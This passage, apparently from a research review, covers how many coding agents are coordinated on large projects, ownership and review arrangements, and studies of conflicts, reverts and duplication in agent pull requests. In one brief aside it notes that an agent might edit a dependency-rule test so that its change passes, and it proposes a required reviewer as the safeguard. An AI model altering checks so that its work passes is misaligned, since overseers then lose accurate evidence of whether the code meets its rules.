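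Cursor's browser had no existing design to copy, and its weaknesses came largely from decisions that nobody had written down. Lin says a vague instruction to implement web specifications led agents to pursue rarely used features in depth. Lin also blames the initial specification for an early architecture that couldn't grow into a full browser. Cursor never meant outsiders to use the browser, and the models were older than the ones used for Bun, so the lack of a reference program may not explain the whole difference in quality.

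### Keeping hundreds of agents apart

People did little of the coding in these projects but put a lot of work into directing the agents. Carlini put most of his effort into tests and feedback. Sumner watched the work for most of the 11 days and, when something went wrong, changed the agents' instructions instead of correcting the code by hand. Cursor's team tried and discarded several ways of organizing the agents before its week-long browser run, which needed no intervention once it started.

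Carlini's agents claimed tasks by adding a text file to a shared folder. If two chose the same task, git made the second choose another. This worked while there were many separate failing tests, but compiling the Linux kernel was a single task. All 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes. Compiling part of the kernel with GCC also solved this problem, because each agent could then look for faults in different files.

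Cursor's first attempt at having agents claim tasks failed. The agents shared a file that only one of them could update at a time, and they often did not release it. Lin reports that twenty agents got through about as much work as two or three. Cursor then had planner agents divide the work among worker agents that did not communicate with each other. Another agent, which checked and merged the workers' output, became a bottleneck, so the team removed it, saying that the workers could resolve conflicts themselves.

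By July, Lin had come to the different view that workers were bad at resolving conflicts and tended either to overwrite the other agent's change or to abandon their own. The new system handed each conflict to a neutral agent. Lin's view may have changed because of the volume of work, which peaked at about 1,000 commits an hour in the browser project and about 1,000 a second in the new system. The neutral agent also handled only conflicts, whereas all work had to pass through the earlier agent.

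Cursor ran its old and new systems on the SQLite task with the same models and time limits, so this is the most useful comparison among the large projects. In the runs with the model Grok 4.5, the team stopped the old system within two hours, after it had produced more than 70,000 merge conflicts. The new system had fewer than 1,000 in four hours and answered 80% of the hidden test queries correctly. Across four combinations of models, the new system scored between 73% and 85% after four hours, compared with 11% to 77% for the old one. It later reached 100% with all four combinations.

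The old system's planners often designed the same thing twice without knowing it. In the Grok run, the program grew to 54 packages, three of them for SQL, the database query language. Under the new system, the program settled at nine packages. The new system required planners to make the design decisions themselves and to ensure that no question was left to two branches of the plan. It also blocked commits to overgrown files until another agent had split them up. Cursor made these changes at the same time as it changed merging and reviewing, so the comparison can't show which change mattered most.

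The new system also let an agent deliberately break code outside its own task when changing a shared interface, as long as it left a comment giving the reason. Other agents would then get compiler errors, find the comment and update their parts. This spares the planner from listing every affected file in advance, but it works only if the compiler can detect the change. A switch from dollars to cents under the same field name would produce no error, so it is safer to rename a field when its meaning changes.

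These decisions also let cheaper models write most of the code. With GPT-5.5 as both planner and worker, the SQLite run cost $10,565. With Opus 4.8 planning and the cheaper Composer 2.5 writing the code, it cost $1,339, and the quality was similar.

### Faults that the tests missed

A program can pass every test and still be badly divided. With Anthropic's Fable 5 as the planner, Cursor's old and new systems both eventually passed all the SQLite tests, but the old system's engine had 64,305 lines and the new system's had 9,908. Duplicated designs add work for whoever changes the program later, even if both copies give correct answers.

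Teams also disagreed about how often the combined program has to work. Late in the compiler project, new features frequently broke old ones, so Carlini added automatic tests and stricter rules to stop commits from breaking existing code. Cursor tried requiring every commit to be correct but gave up because, with hundreds of agents, one small error could hold up all of them, and many would try to fix it and get in each other's way. Lin recommends accepting a small, steady number of errors and having an agent regularly repair a separate copy for release. The strict rule suits small teams better than large ones because fewer agents have to wait when something breaks.

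The compiler could build Linux for three types of processor and passed 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites. But it relied on GCC for one stage of booting Linux on ordinary PCs, its own assembler and linker were still unreliable, and its output ran slowly. Carlini tried hard to fix several such problems but did not fully succeed. In a review quoted by Willison, Chris Lattner, the creator of the compiler system LLVM, called it "a competent textbook implementation". The project used Opus 4.6, which newer models have long since overtaken.

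Bun is a stronger test of quality because people depend on it. Willison (2026) found the names of 563 of its Rust source files inside the released version of Claude Code. For each change to Bun, at least two reviewing agents saw only the changed code and were told to assume it was wrong. One caught code that compiled and looked plausible but released memory while an outside library was still using it.

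Even so, the reviewers and the million checks missed 19 known regressions (things that had worked before the translation), which the team has since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently, so they would probably have occurred with a single agent too. One looks more like a failed hand-off. An agent set the size limit for a table of file names to a temporary value of 64 and noted in a comment that a later phase would supply the real one, but none did. The original value was 2,048, and the smaller one cut the number of names Bun could hold from 8.4 million to about 270,000, which some real projects exceeded.

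## Giving parts of the architecture an owner

A lasting owner for each part of a program might catch unfinished work, such as the temporary size limit in Bun that no agent replaced. But "owner" can mean someone who has made most of the changes to a part, someone who knows its design and the reasons behind it, or someone with the authority to approve or refuse changes.

In a small human team, one person often fits all three descriptions. When agents do the work, it is much easier to end up with nobody who does. In the hotel booking program, finished sessions may have written nearly all of `booking.py`, the reasons for its design may be recorded only in a note, and the person who approves changes may have read neither the code nor the note.

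A person can accept responsibility for code that nobody understands. *It Is Not My Code Anymore* (2026) describes a study by Seo, Deldari and Mentis with 30 participants. The more of the code AI contributed, the less the participants felt it was theirs, but they remained about as willing to answer for it in a live system.

### Measuring ownership from the commit history

Researchers mostly measure ownership by who made the changes, because repositories record it. *Don't Touch My Code!* (Bird, Nagappan and colleagues, 2011) examined ownership in Windows Vista and Windows 7. It defined a contributor's share as the fraction of a component's commits made by that person. A *minor contributor* has less than 5%, and a *major contributor* has more. The component's ownership value is its top contributor's share.

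Suppose Ana makes 60 of a component's 100 commits, Ben makes 34, and six other people make one each. The component has an ownership value of 60%, two major contributors and six minor ones. *Code Ownership* (2024) points out that counting lines of code instead of commits can give a different owner. Someone who wrote 2,000 lines in one commit may own most of the lines.

Bird and colleagues found that Windows binaries with many minor contributors tended to have more faults before and after release. According to *U Owns the Code That Changes* (2023), the link was strong and remained after Bird's team controlled for size, complexity and churn. When the team removed the minor contributors' changes from the data, models that predicted defects from people's contributions became much less accurate.

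The same five researchers had already compared Vista with two open-source programs in *An Analysis of the Effect of Code Ownership on Software Quality* (Gall, Devanbu and colleagues, 2010). They found the strongest relationship in Vista, a weaker one in the programming tool Eclipse and the weakest in the browser Firefox. They suggested that failures in open-source projects depend more on team size than on how members share the work.

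*Code Ownership in Open-Source Software* (Foucault, Falleri and Blanc, 2014) repeated the Windows analysis on seven Java projects. Packages (groups of related Java files) with more minor contributors had more bugs. Over each project's whole history, the correlation ranged from 0.44 to 0.73, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. After controlling for package size, it ranged from −0.05 to 0.41. Five of the seven correlations were still statistically significant, so the paper goes too far in concluding that no relationship remains among packages of similar size.

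The result also depended on the period counted. In Equinox, an Eclipse component, packages with a dominant contributor had fewer bugs when the count covered the whole history (a correlation of −0.49) but more when it covered only the latest release (0.60).

In a second open-source study, *On the Usefulness of Ownership Metrics in Open-Source Software Projects*, Foucault, Teyton and colleagues (2015) examined seven other projects in six programming languages. They identified the bug fixes by hand because automatic methods make too many mistakes. The number of minor contributors again correlated with the number of bugs, but it also correlated so closely with the total number of developers (at least 0.896) that it added no information. The best predictor in every project was size, number of changes or number of developers. The top contributor's share added almost nothing in five of the seven.

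*Code Ownership and Software Quality* (Greiler, Herzig and Czerwonka, 2015) is another study of Microsoft software, covering six releases of Office, Office 365, Exchange and Windows. They examined files and directories rather than binaries, because splitting up a binary to give it a clearer owner would rarely make sense. A single file has few contributors, so they raised the threshold for a minor contributor to 50%.

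| Study | Component | Correlation of bugs with minor contributors | Correlation of bugs with top contributor's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foucault and colleagues, Java projects | Package, whole history | 0.44 to 0.73 | −0.49 to 0.23 |
| Foucault and colleagues, six languages | Module | 0.56 to 0.80 | −0.62 to −0.02 |
| Greiler and colleagues | File | 0.26 to 0.50 | −0.48 to −0.25 |
| Greiler and colleagues | Directory | 0.51 to 0.69 | −0.65 to −0.42 |

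For directories, Greiler and colleagues used the percentage of minor contributors, so that large directories would not score badly just because more people work on them. The open-source correlations are about as high as Microsoft's before any controls. The open-source results are weaker mainly after controlling for size and the number of developers.

Greiler and colleagues also used ownership alone to predict which directories contained a bug. Typically, about 76% of the directories they flagged did contain one, and they found about 60% of all directories with bugs. For a model based only on the number of edits, 19% of flagged directories contained a bug. Ownership is therefore unlikely to be just a stand-in for how often the code changed, but the comparison model left out size and complexity.

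### Does weak ownership cause defects?

The usual explanation for these results is that minor contributors know less about the code and so make more mistakes. But code may also have many contributors because it is difficult or already has bugs that need fixing.

Greiler and colleagues partly dealt with the second possibility by leaving bug fixes out of their ownership counts. Including them made little difference. Difficult code is harder to rule out as an explanation. Files without a majority contributor had six times as many bugs on average, and 90% of directories had no such files. Office engineers said that some of this code was changing hands or being restructured, and that some dealt with matters that affect every team. Any of these conditions could produce bugs even if one person made all the changes.

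The interviews also showed that two different arrangements can produce the same low ownership share. Office discourages strong ownership, so engineers work on many files, but an expert in the area approves their changes. The engineers were comfortable with this, but they worried about files that several people were changing without anyone having planned it.

Some evidence even points the other way. Rahman and Devanbu, as cited by Foucault and colleagues, found that individual lines of open-source code involved in bugs were strongly associated with a single developer. *U Owns the Code That Changes* reports that people with a small share of the code resolve issues more slowly when the code is low quality, so unfamiliarity and difficult code may make each other worse.

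These studies give good reason to review and test code more carefully when many people have changed it, but they don't show that giving the same code to one person would remove the bugs. Greiler and colleagues advise against imposing strong ownership without first finding out why the current ownership is weak, partly because strong ownership stops knowledge from spreading.

An experiment could test this with agents by randomly assigning some modules to a continuing owner and the others to fresh sessions, with the same model and tasks for both groups. If the fresh sessions also received the owner's notes, the difference between the groups would show what a continuing context adds to written records.

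### Forty sessions directed by one person

The human measures are based on the assumption that a contributor remembers earlier work. Suppose a module has 40 commits, each from a different agent session, and one person started all the sessions, 30 in Claude Code and 10 in Codex.

| What counts as one contributor | Top share | Minor contributors | Major contributors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each session | 2.5% | 40 | 0 |
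| Each agent product | 75% | 0 | 2 |
| The person | 100% | 0 | 1 |

The same 40 commits can count as the weakest possible ownership or the strongest, depending on who is counted as the contributor. Counting sessions also gives odd results for modules with short histories. If ten sessions make one commit each, every session has 10% of the commits and counts as a major contributor, although it knows no more about the module than one of the forty sessions did.

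A session can read a whole module before editing it, so a 2.5% share is poor evidence that it didn't understand the code. It may well have lacked the reasons behind earlier decisions. A single session that made all 40 commits would have known those reasons while it ran, but they would be just as unavailable after it ended. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) points out that code review and named authors are useful partly because someone can question the author later. Nobody can question a session that has ended.

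Counting by product is also misleading in another way. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) followed merged agent pull requests in popular open-source projects and checked who fixed the faults in them. The same agent product made the fix in 69.6% of 263 cases, and the researchers conclude that agents largely finish their own job. But the figure may mostly reflect which product each project uses, and it doesn't show that any knowledge of the design carried over from one session to the next.

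*Software Engineering in the Agent Era* (2026) treats one person, together with that person's agents, tools and local context, as the unit that does software work, and counts a change of person as a hand-off. This comes closest to tracking who knows the design when the person made the main decisions and can still explain them.

It can also credit people with knowledge they don't have. In *Is This Code Mine?* (2026), students directing agents read a median of 30% of the generated code before committing it, and 45% of the students read no more than a fifth. One student wrote, "I was the engineer of the construction, and the AI was the bricklayer". Such a person might know why the booking program needs its own cache, but not know that a later session has replaced that cache.

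So the count by person is the better default, but neither count shows whether the 40 sessions were well informed or guessing. A more direct measure would be the share of changes for which the session or a reviewer had read the module's current design decisions before the merge. If that was true of 36 of the 40 commits, the score would be 90%. The measure's usefulness would depend on the quality of the written decisions, and researchers would still have to test whether it predicts defects.

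Research on human developers supports counting reviewers toward ownership. *Revisiting Code Ownership and its Relationship with Software Quality* (Thongtanunam, McIntosh and colleagues, 2016) studied Qt and OpenStack, two large open-source systems. Between 67% and 86% of the developers involved with a module had never written a change to it, so a count of commits would miss them, but they reviewed 21% to 39% of its changes.

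### Five ways to provide an owner

The practical options preserve different kinds of knowledge and give different people or tools the power to refuse a change.

| Form of ownership | What lasts | Who can refuse a change | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human architect | One person's understanding of the design | The architect, if merging needs approval | The architect's time, and delays |
| Lasting orchestrator | Decisions and reasons still in its context | The orchestrator, but only for its own subagents | A long context that it must keep uncluttered |
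| One agent with memory per module | The notes it has saved | No one, unless merging needs its approval | Maintaining the notes, and extra agent runs |
| Required reviewers | A list of who must approve what | The listed reviewers | Review time |
| Enforced dependency rules | The rules, but often not the reasons | An automatic check | Writing the rules and handling exceptions |

A human architect can connect decisions made months apart and explain them to any new session. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) examined the views of four experienced practitioners, who all keep a human responsible for the result. They differ on how closely to read the code. Mitchell Hashimoto wants a thorough manual review before any AI-written code ships, while another no longer reads much code but still thinks hard about architecture and dependencies.

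The amount of code makes close reading difficult. *Agentic process evidence* quotes Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, as writing in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code and engineers approved it. None of these sources compares agents that have an architect with agents that don't. The students' reading habits show that a person put in charge of code may not know it.

A *lasting orchestrator* can carry the reasons for a design from one subtask to the next, at least until compaction removes them or the session ends. It can reject a subagent's work but has no authority over agents that other people run. Garg's rules for this arrangement include treating overlapping file ownership as a sign that tasks belong together, and forbidding commands that affect the whole repository while several agents are writing. Garg added the second rule after a subagent temporarily set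 aside uncommitted changes while others were working in the same folder, although nothing broke that time.

Garg set these rules for one model, Claude Sonnet 5, and didn't measure whether they reduced defects. Cursor's SQLite experiment is closer to a test. It made planners responsible for design decisions, but it also made other changes, and the planners were needed for only one project.

*One agent with memory per module* would extend the same idea across many jobs. When someone proposed a change to the booking module, the tool would start an agent with that module's saved decisions and ask it to write or review the change. Only the notes persist between jobs, because the agent starts afresh each time. If the notes are wrong, the agent acting as owner will defend the wrong design.

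No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have tested this arrangement directly. AECP gave each module to one worker, but only for a single job. General memory systems have mostly failed to improve results on bug fixes. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works, finds that researchers have focused more on how agents store and retrieve memories than on how to govern their lasting state as a whole. A module owner needs such governance, including a rule for who may change its notes.

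### Required reviewers

GitHub lets a project name owners in a file called CODEOWNERS. For the booking program it might look like this.

```
*              @hotel/core
/booking.py    @ana
/report.py     @ben
```

The first line makes the core team the default owner, and the later lines override it for two files. When a pull request changes `booking.py`, GitHub requests a review from Ana. The pull request can still be merged without an owner's approval unless the project also turns on a branch protection rule that requires it.

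*Automated Code Review Assignments* (Lulla, Kula and Treude, 2025) found a CODEOWNERS file in only 675 of GitHub's 10,000 most popular repositories. The typical file had two rules. Projects tended to cover either at least 90% of their files or no more than 10%, and the specific rules often protected build settings, documentation and licenses instead of program code. The listed owners were often not the people who had written the most lines.

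In a sample of 222 repositories with more than 840,000 pull requests, the listed owners reviewed and approved more after the project adopted the file. People who owned code by contribution reviewed less per pull request. Merge times grew more slowly than before, or fell. So required reviewers don't necessarily slow a project down, but they concentrate the work on fewer people. Lulla and colleagues did not measure defects, and their data end in October 2024, before coding agents were common.

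An approval also has little value if the reviewer doesn't know the code. Thongtanunam and colleagues found that modules were more likely to have defects after release when a larger proportion of their reviewers lacked expertise. A fresh agent that reviews only the changed lines could have the same weakness, although it can read the rest of the module if its instructions and tools allow. Many agent pull requests also have no recorded human review (61.4% in a study by Duma and colleagues, cited by Takerngsaksiri and colleagues).

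### Dependency rules that a program enforces

A program can check some decisions, so they don't need a reviewer. For example, a test can enforce a rule that the report code may use the booking module's public functions but must never read its storage directly.

```python
def test_report_does_not_read_booking_storage():
    for module in imports_of("report.py"):
        assert module != "booking_storage"
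```

`imports_of` is a helper that lists the modules a file uses. If the project runs this test before every merge and blocks the merge when the test fails, an agent can't break the rule by accident, even if it has never read the design. The agent might still change the test, so the test file needs its own required reviewer.

*ContextCov* (2026) turns rules like this from agents' instruction files into automatic checks. Its example is the code editor VS Code, whose layers may depend on each other only in certain directions. An agent asked for a general function to tidy up file paths might put it in the `workbench` layer, beside the code that calls it. That works for the immediate task but can break the layering when code elsewhere needs the function. A program can detect a forbidden import, but checking a rule about a module's purpose requires judgment, so ContextCov gives such rules to a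 language model, which warns of possible violations.

*Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) reviews earlier research and reports that developers seldom test their architectural rules and rarely fix the violations that checking tools find. Projects that run the checks automatically with each change can catch and fix violations before every release. An older project can start with a *ratchet*, a check that allows existing violations but rejects new ones.

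In a benchmark of ten checkers, the tools found an average of only 77% of the dependencies in the test code. Even a perfect import checker would miss a change from dollars to cents. The rule preserves one decision very reliably, but it can't detect when the design needs a different one.

### Changes that cross components

Problems can arise between components even when each one has a clear owner. At both companies that Cataldo and Herbsleb studied, each component belonged to exactly one team, yet weaker links between the people working on connected code were associated with more failures.

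The CODEOWNERS example has the same gap. An agent changes prices from dollars to cents in `booking.py`, and GitHub asks Ana, who owns that file, to approve the change. Ana knows the booking module well, sees that its tests pass, and approves. Nobody asks Ben, who owns `report.py`, because the pull request doesn't change his file. `report.py` still treats the prices as dollars, so the monthly revenue figure is wrong.

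Approval therefore has to depend on which parts a change affects as well as which files it edits. The project can list the modules that rely on each shared interface and ask their owners to approve changes to it too. It can find connections missing from the list by looking at which files have changed together in the past. If Ana and Ben are on the same line of the CODEOWNERS file, GitHub accepts approval from either of them, so the project would need a separate check that requires both.

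The owners may also disagree. Ana may want cents to avoid rounding errors, while Ben may have customers whose spreadsheets expect dollars. Someone who knows both requirements has to decide, either an architect or an orchestrator that the owners have agreed to follow. Whoever decides should assign one agent to change both sides, as successful pairs in ParallACT often did, and run the integration test before the merge.

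Involving every affected owner takes time, so it makes sense only for decisions that change what other parts rely on. If Ana changes how the booking module stores its data but every public function behaves the same, Ben doesn't need to approve the change.

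## Checking real repositories for boundary defects

Benchmarks made of likely collisions, such as *CooperBench*, can't show how often separately made parts fail to fit together in everyday work. Public repositories contain millions of everyday changes, many of them by agents, but they record very little about how anyone divided the work.

### What a repository doesn't record

A commit records which lines changed, when, under whose account and with what message. A pull request adds a description, review comments, test results and the name of whoever merged it. Neither normally contains the prompt, the files the agent had read, or the point where its session condensed the earlier conversation. Suppose two Codex pull requests for the hotel booking program appear an hour apart. The repository would look the same whether they came from one long session, two subagents with the same brief, or the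 agents of two people who have never met.

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) cites research by Baumann and colleagues on 6,000 sessions, in which only 44% of the agent-written code survived into the final commits. If an orchestrator repairs a mismatch between two subagents' work before committing, the repository's history may not show it.

Even authorship is uncertain, because researchers recognize agent work by optional signatures, such as a bot account or a line in the commit message naming Claude as co-author. Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Agent or Human?* that Claude Code lets users replace that line with any text and that Cursor lets them turn off its own. Codex labels its pull requests but not its commits, and Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found a marker on fewer than 2% of the commits. *Agentic Much?* (2026) uses nearly 200 rules to detect traces of 63 agents,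 but it still has to count unsigned commits as human work.

Sometimes nobody can tell whether an AI agent wrote a change. One pull request to an open-source media player changed 95 files and added 8,770 lines without any agent's signature. The maintainer closed it as probably AI-generated, but the contributor said that AI tools had only helped with autocompletion.

Horikawa and colleagues tested whether software could recognize agent commits with the signatures removed, using 7.8 million commits from 1,226 repositories. Given one agent commit and one human commit, the best detector rated the agent's as more likely to be an agent's about 86% of the time, mostly because agents write longer messages and make larger changes. But only about 6% of the recent commits carried an agent's signature, so even a low false alarm rate can produce more false alarms than correct detections. For example, if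 a detector caught half of the agent commits and wrongly flagged 6% of the human ones, only about a third of the commits it flagged would be agent commits. The best precision the researchers achieved was 33%. Some of the apparent false alarms may have been unsigned agent commits, because the researchers also used signatures to label the commits for scoring.

A comparison between agents and people therefore counts some AI-written code as human, which tends to make the two groups look more alike than they are.

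### Overlapping pull requests

Xu and colleagues examined 33,596 agent pull requests in 2,807 repositories, from December 2024 to July 2025, and found that 79.4% were open at the same time as another agent pull request in the same repository. The overlap was concentrated in busy projects. Only 40.2% of the repositories had any, and ten accounted for 91.4% of the overlapping pairs.

In 99.5% of the pairs, both pull requests came from the same product, usually Codex. Xu and colleagues call these pairs "intra-agent", but the product name doesn't identify who or what did the work, and two Codex pull requests may share no context.

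To find out how often such pairs conflict, the researchers took one pair from each of 747 repositories and had git merge the two branches. The test worked for 716 pairs. Git found textual conflicts in 19.8% of the same-product pairs and 41.7% of the different-product pairs. One explanation is that different-product pairs often involve different people, who are less likely to have given their agents a common brief. But the study didn't control for anything, and the different-product pairs came from only 122 repositories, which may have been unusual in other ways.

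Some of the conflicts may not come from poor coordination. A user can ask for the same change twice and keep the better version, and the two attempts will probably conflict. In 15.1% of the conflicts that git reported, both pull requests had created the same file with different contents, which is consistent with either two attempts at one task or two people independently having the same idea. In another 26.8%, one pull request edited a file that the other deleted. Those look more like conflicting design decisions, although git can't show whether either agent knew of the other's plan.

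*AGENTICFLICT* (Ogenrwot and Businge, 2026) tested merging agent pull requests into the main version of the program, rather than with each other. Of 107,026 simulated merges, 27.67% conflicted. Larger pull requests conflicted more often. The rate was about 10% among the smallest, which typically changed 2 lines, and nearly 30% in a group that typically changed 25. The rate also varied by agent, from about 15% for Copilot to 32% for Codex.

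This rate is probably higher than the rate for all agent work, because the sample leaves out every merged pull request. Ogenrwot and Businge excluded those because git keeps no record of conflicts that developers resolved before merging. But a conflict is also a reason to abandon a pull request, so unmerged ones probably conflict more often than merged ones did. Pull requests that were still open also had to merge with the latest main version, which changes more the longer they wait. The simulation's 29,609 conflicts amount to 3.2% of the 932,791 pull requests in the full collection. The true overall rate must be higher than that, because some merged pull requests will have had conflicts too, but nobody knows by how much.

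Ghiotto and colleagues, cited by Ogenrwot and Businge, studied 2,731 Java projects and found that nearly 20% of human developers' merges needed manual work.

| Study | What git merged | Textual conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Two open agent pull requests, same product | 19.8% |
| Xu and colleagues | Two open agent pull requests, different products | 41.7% |
| Ogenrwot and Businge | One unmerged agent pull request and the main version | 27.67% |
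| Ghiotto and colleagues | Past merges in human Java projects | Nearly 20% |

The last row is not a fair baseline for the others because it covers merges that developers carried out, in one language, while the agent rows include many merges that nobody wanted. The near match between human developers and same-product agents is probably a coincidence. A fair comparison would run the same simulation on human and agent pull requests of similar size and age in the same repositories. Ogenrwot and Businge plan to add human pull requests from the same repositories. For now, these figures give no good reason to think that agents conflict more or less often than people do.

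### Why textual conflicts are a poor stand-in

Even a fair comparison of conflict rates would be weak evidence about boundary defects, because git reports a textual conflict before the merge, when it is often easy to fix. If two agents each add a link to the same line of the booking program's help page, a developer can resolve the conflict in a few seconds by keeping both links. But the mismatch between dollars and cents in the revenue report would merge without any warning.

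So a count of conflicts includes many harmless clashes and misses many serious mismatches. Xu and colleagues call their conflict rates a conservative lower bound on the trouble caused by uncoordinated work. The rates aren't a lower bound on boundary defects, because much of the conflicting code would work together once someone had put the lines in order.

A count of git's warnings is more misleading for some kinds of work than for others. In ParallACT, git warned about nearly all the contradictory pairs of changes that passed alone but failed together, but fewer than half of the complementary pairs that failed this way.

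Running the merged programs would be better. For each pair of pull requests that merges cleanly, researchers could run the tests from both on the original program with each change alone and with both. If a test passes with its own change alone but fails with both, one change has interfered with the other. Xu and colleagues suggest extending their method to build and semantic failures, which they did not measure. Running the tests is much harder than checking whether git can merge the changes, because old versions of a program often no longer build. It would also miss a mismatch that neither agent's tests exercise, such as the one over cents.

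### Reverts and later fixes

Boundary defects that get past the merge should eventually cause trouble, so researchers also look at what happens after it. The simplest sign of trouble is a *revert*, a commit that undoes an earlier change. In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, Kraishan (2026) followed 26,283 merged pull requests for 90 days.

| Author | Merged pull requests | With a revert within 90 days |
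|---|---|---|
| Codex | 17,756 | 6.1% |
| Claude Code | 267 | 10.5% |
| Cursor | 946 | 11.4% |
| Humans | About 3,000 | 11.5% |
| Copilot | 2,094 | 12.5% |
| Devin | 2,185 | 14.5% |

Only Codex and Devin differed significantly from the human developers, in opposite directions. Kraishan concludes that the product matters more than whether the author is an agent. But people choose which product gets which task, so an agent given easy tasks will look careful. Most of the agent pull requests also came from repositories outside the human sample.

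Kraishan looked at later commits to the file that each pull request had changed most, and flagged those whose messages resembled a revert. This measure is loose because a flagged commit may have undone somebody else's change to the same file.

Takerngsaksiri and colleagues looked for later bug fixes that touched a file from the original pull request, then checked whether each one repaired that particular change. Within 30 days, 22.9% of merged agent pull requests had a later fix that touched one of the same files, but only 4.5% had a fix confirmed to repair the original change.

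By this stricter measure, agents did worse than people. Over the same period, 3.68% of merged agent pull requests needed a confirmed fix, compared with 2.34% of human ones. Within the same repositories, the odds of needing a confirmed fix were 1.62 times as high for agent pull requests, with a plausible range from 1.10 to 2.39. Codex had the fewest reverts of the five products but the highest rate of confirmed fixes, at 5.5%. Either the two measures capture different problems or differences between repositories distort one of them.

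Both studies also looked for fixes in the files that the original pull request changed, where a boundary defect is least likely to show up. When a change to `booking.py` breaks the revenue report, the repair may well be in `report.py`, which the pull request never touched. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses fixes in other files. The higher odds for agents are therefore evidence that their changes contain more faults, but not specifically more faults between separately made parts.

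The most reassuring evidence comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a study of 802 developers at a software firm. In June 2025, the firm's chief technology officer ordered developers to double their output with AI. By April 2026, the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2, and AI had written about 90% of them by the company's own labels. The share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly, and starting to use AI didn't raise that share for individual developers.

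This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but weaker evidence about boundary defects. He and his colleagues also checked whether developers had to open a bug fix soon after merging AI-written code. They found nothing unusual, but they looked only for fixes by the same developer in the same repository. The company had more than a thousand repositories, and if one team's change broke another team's service, the second team's repair would not count. Bug fixes per developer also grew faster than total pull requests, by 2.6 times compared with 1.8 times. He and his colleagues couldn't tell whether these fixes repaired old code or the new AI-written code.

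People also have to notice a fault before they can revert it, so a steady revert rate could mean either that quality held up or that fewer people were looking. Over the study, the share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Agent work in open-source projects also often merges without a second opinion. In *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful*, Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues (2026) found that submitters did the merging themselves for 77.5% of merged agent pull requests, compared with 57.6% of human ones.

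### Duplicated code and decaying structure

Duplicated code is a more direct sign of context fragmentation. An agent that hasn't seen an existing function is likely to write a second version, and both will pass their tests. Problems arise later, when someone fixes one copy without knowing about the other.

*More Code, Less Reuse* (2026) found that agents produce more of this redundancy than human developers. It counted *Type-4 clones*, pieces of code that do the same thing but are written differently, so a search for matching text won't find them. Reviewers didn't seem to mind the redundancy, and were less negative about AI-generated pull requests than about human ones.

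A single agent can also duplicate code. *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (2026) gave agents a series of requests in real repositories, where each request called for code that already existed. On the first request, the agents read 83.6% of the relevant code on average. By the fifth, they read only 35.4%, and they sometimes rewrote functions they had written a few requests earlier. Two copies of a function in a repository therefore don't show that two contexts wrote them.

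In *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, Farrag (2026) searched review comments for signs that coding agents lacked knowledge of the wider program. In one project, an agent had documented a function for evaluating data, and the reviewer pointed out that people more often use another version, defined in a file the agent hadn't changed. Farrag wrote a program to find comments like this one, which name existing code outside the change. It flagged 6.5% of 92,042 review comments on agent pull requests in 2,034 repositories.

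Such comments are more common in larger repositories. Each tenfold increase in the number of code files multiplied the odds by 1.35, so a rate of 6% in a repository of 300 files would correspond to about 8% in one of 3,000. This fits the idea that each change depends on more unseen code as a program grows. But human pull requests in the same repositories showed a similar pattern, and Farrag found no robust difference between the two groups. One possible reason is that many agent pull requests come from the accounts of developers who know the repository well and can tell the agent where to look. The measure also depends on reviewers noticing what is missing, and a pointer to better code doesn't necessarily indicate a fault.

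Evidence on the structure of whole programs is harder to interpret. *Mining Architectural Quality Under Agentic AI Adoption* (2026) cites a study of 806 open-source projects in which warnings from automatic code checkers rose by 30% and code complexity by 41% after developers adopted Cursor. These measures mostly describe the inside of functions and files. A well-divided program can contain a long, tangled function, and two tidy modules can depend on each other. *Mining Architectural Quality* therefore examines *architectural smells*, such as these circular dependencies, in Java projects before and after they adopted agents.

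It measures these smells relative to program size, which can hide a problem when agents make the program grow. If a program goes from 10 circular dependencies to 15 while doubling in size, their density falls by a quarter, even though developers have five more to deal with. In a literature review, Farrag gives the same warning about Java projects that adopted agents.

Orlanski and colleagues compared agents' code with human repositories, whose structure has changed only slightly since agents and AI assistants became common. Of the 321 repositories with enough commits before and after January 2024, 59% had a larger share of their complexity in heavily branched functions afterwards. The typical increase was about half of what an agent in their benchmark added in a single stage. Many other things changed after 2024, so AI may not be the cause.

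These studies measure the quality of agent-written code, but none separates work divided among several contexts from work done in one. To find out how dividing the work affects quality, researchers need to know which session made each change and what that session had seen.

### A congruence study for coding agents

No published study seems to have calculated socio-technical congruence for agent sessions. Destefanis and Aste come closest, but they mention congruence as a related tradition and don't compare the coordination each task required with the coordination that took place.

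Some of the data for such a study exist. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* analyzes 20,574 real coding sessions and cites another collection of 11,579 sessions from 1,300 repositories. Session logs can contain the prompts and file reads that commits leave out. A study could start from these logs and then test its findings with an experiment.

Researchers would take pairs of sessions or subagents that worked on the same repository within, say, 30 days of each other. They would calculate each pair's coordination requirement from the history before either one started, so that the pair's own commits don't help create the dependency. A pair is a better unit than a whole job because many jobs involve only two sessions, and the congruence of such a job can only be 0 or 1.

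**The links.** A single yes-or-no measure would hide too much, so the study should record several kinds of link for each pair:

- the same person or orchestrator directed both
- one session read the other's changed code before finishing its own work
- the two exchanged messages
- both had the same written statement of the decision that connects their parts

The last kind comes closest to what the invoice experiment lacked. Two people would have to judge whether a statement settles the decision, without knowing whether the code later failed. The logs would also need to include files read through the command line.

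Researchers should count a fault as a boundary defect only if it appears with both changes together and is absent with either one alone. To check this, they could run the tests from both sessions, along with an integration test written by someone who has both requests but doesn't know how the sessions were linked. They could also examine bug fixes over the next 90 days in any file, including files that neither session touched. When one session builds on another's code, the later change can't be tested alone, so reviewers would have to decide whether the later session misunderstood the earlier one or simply made a mistake.

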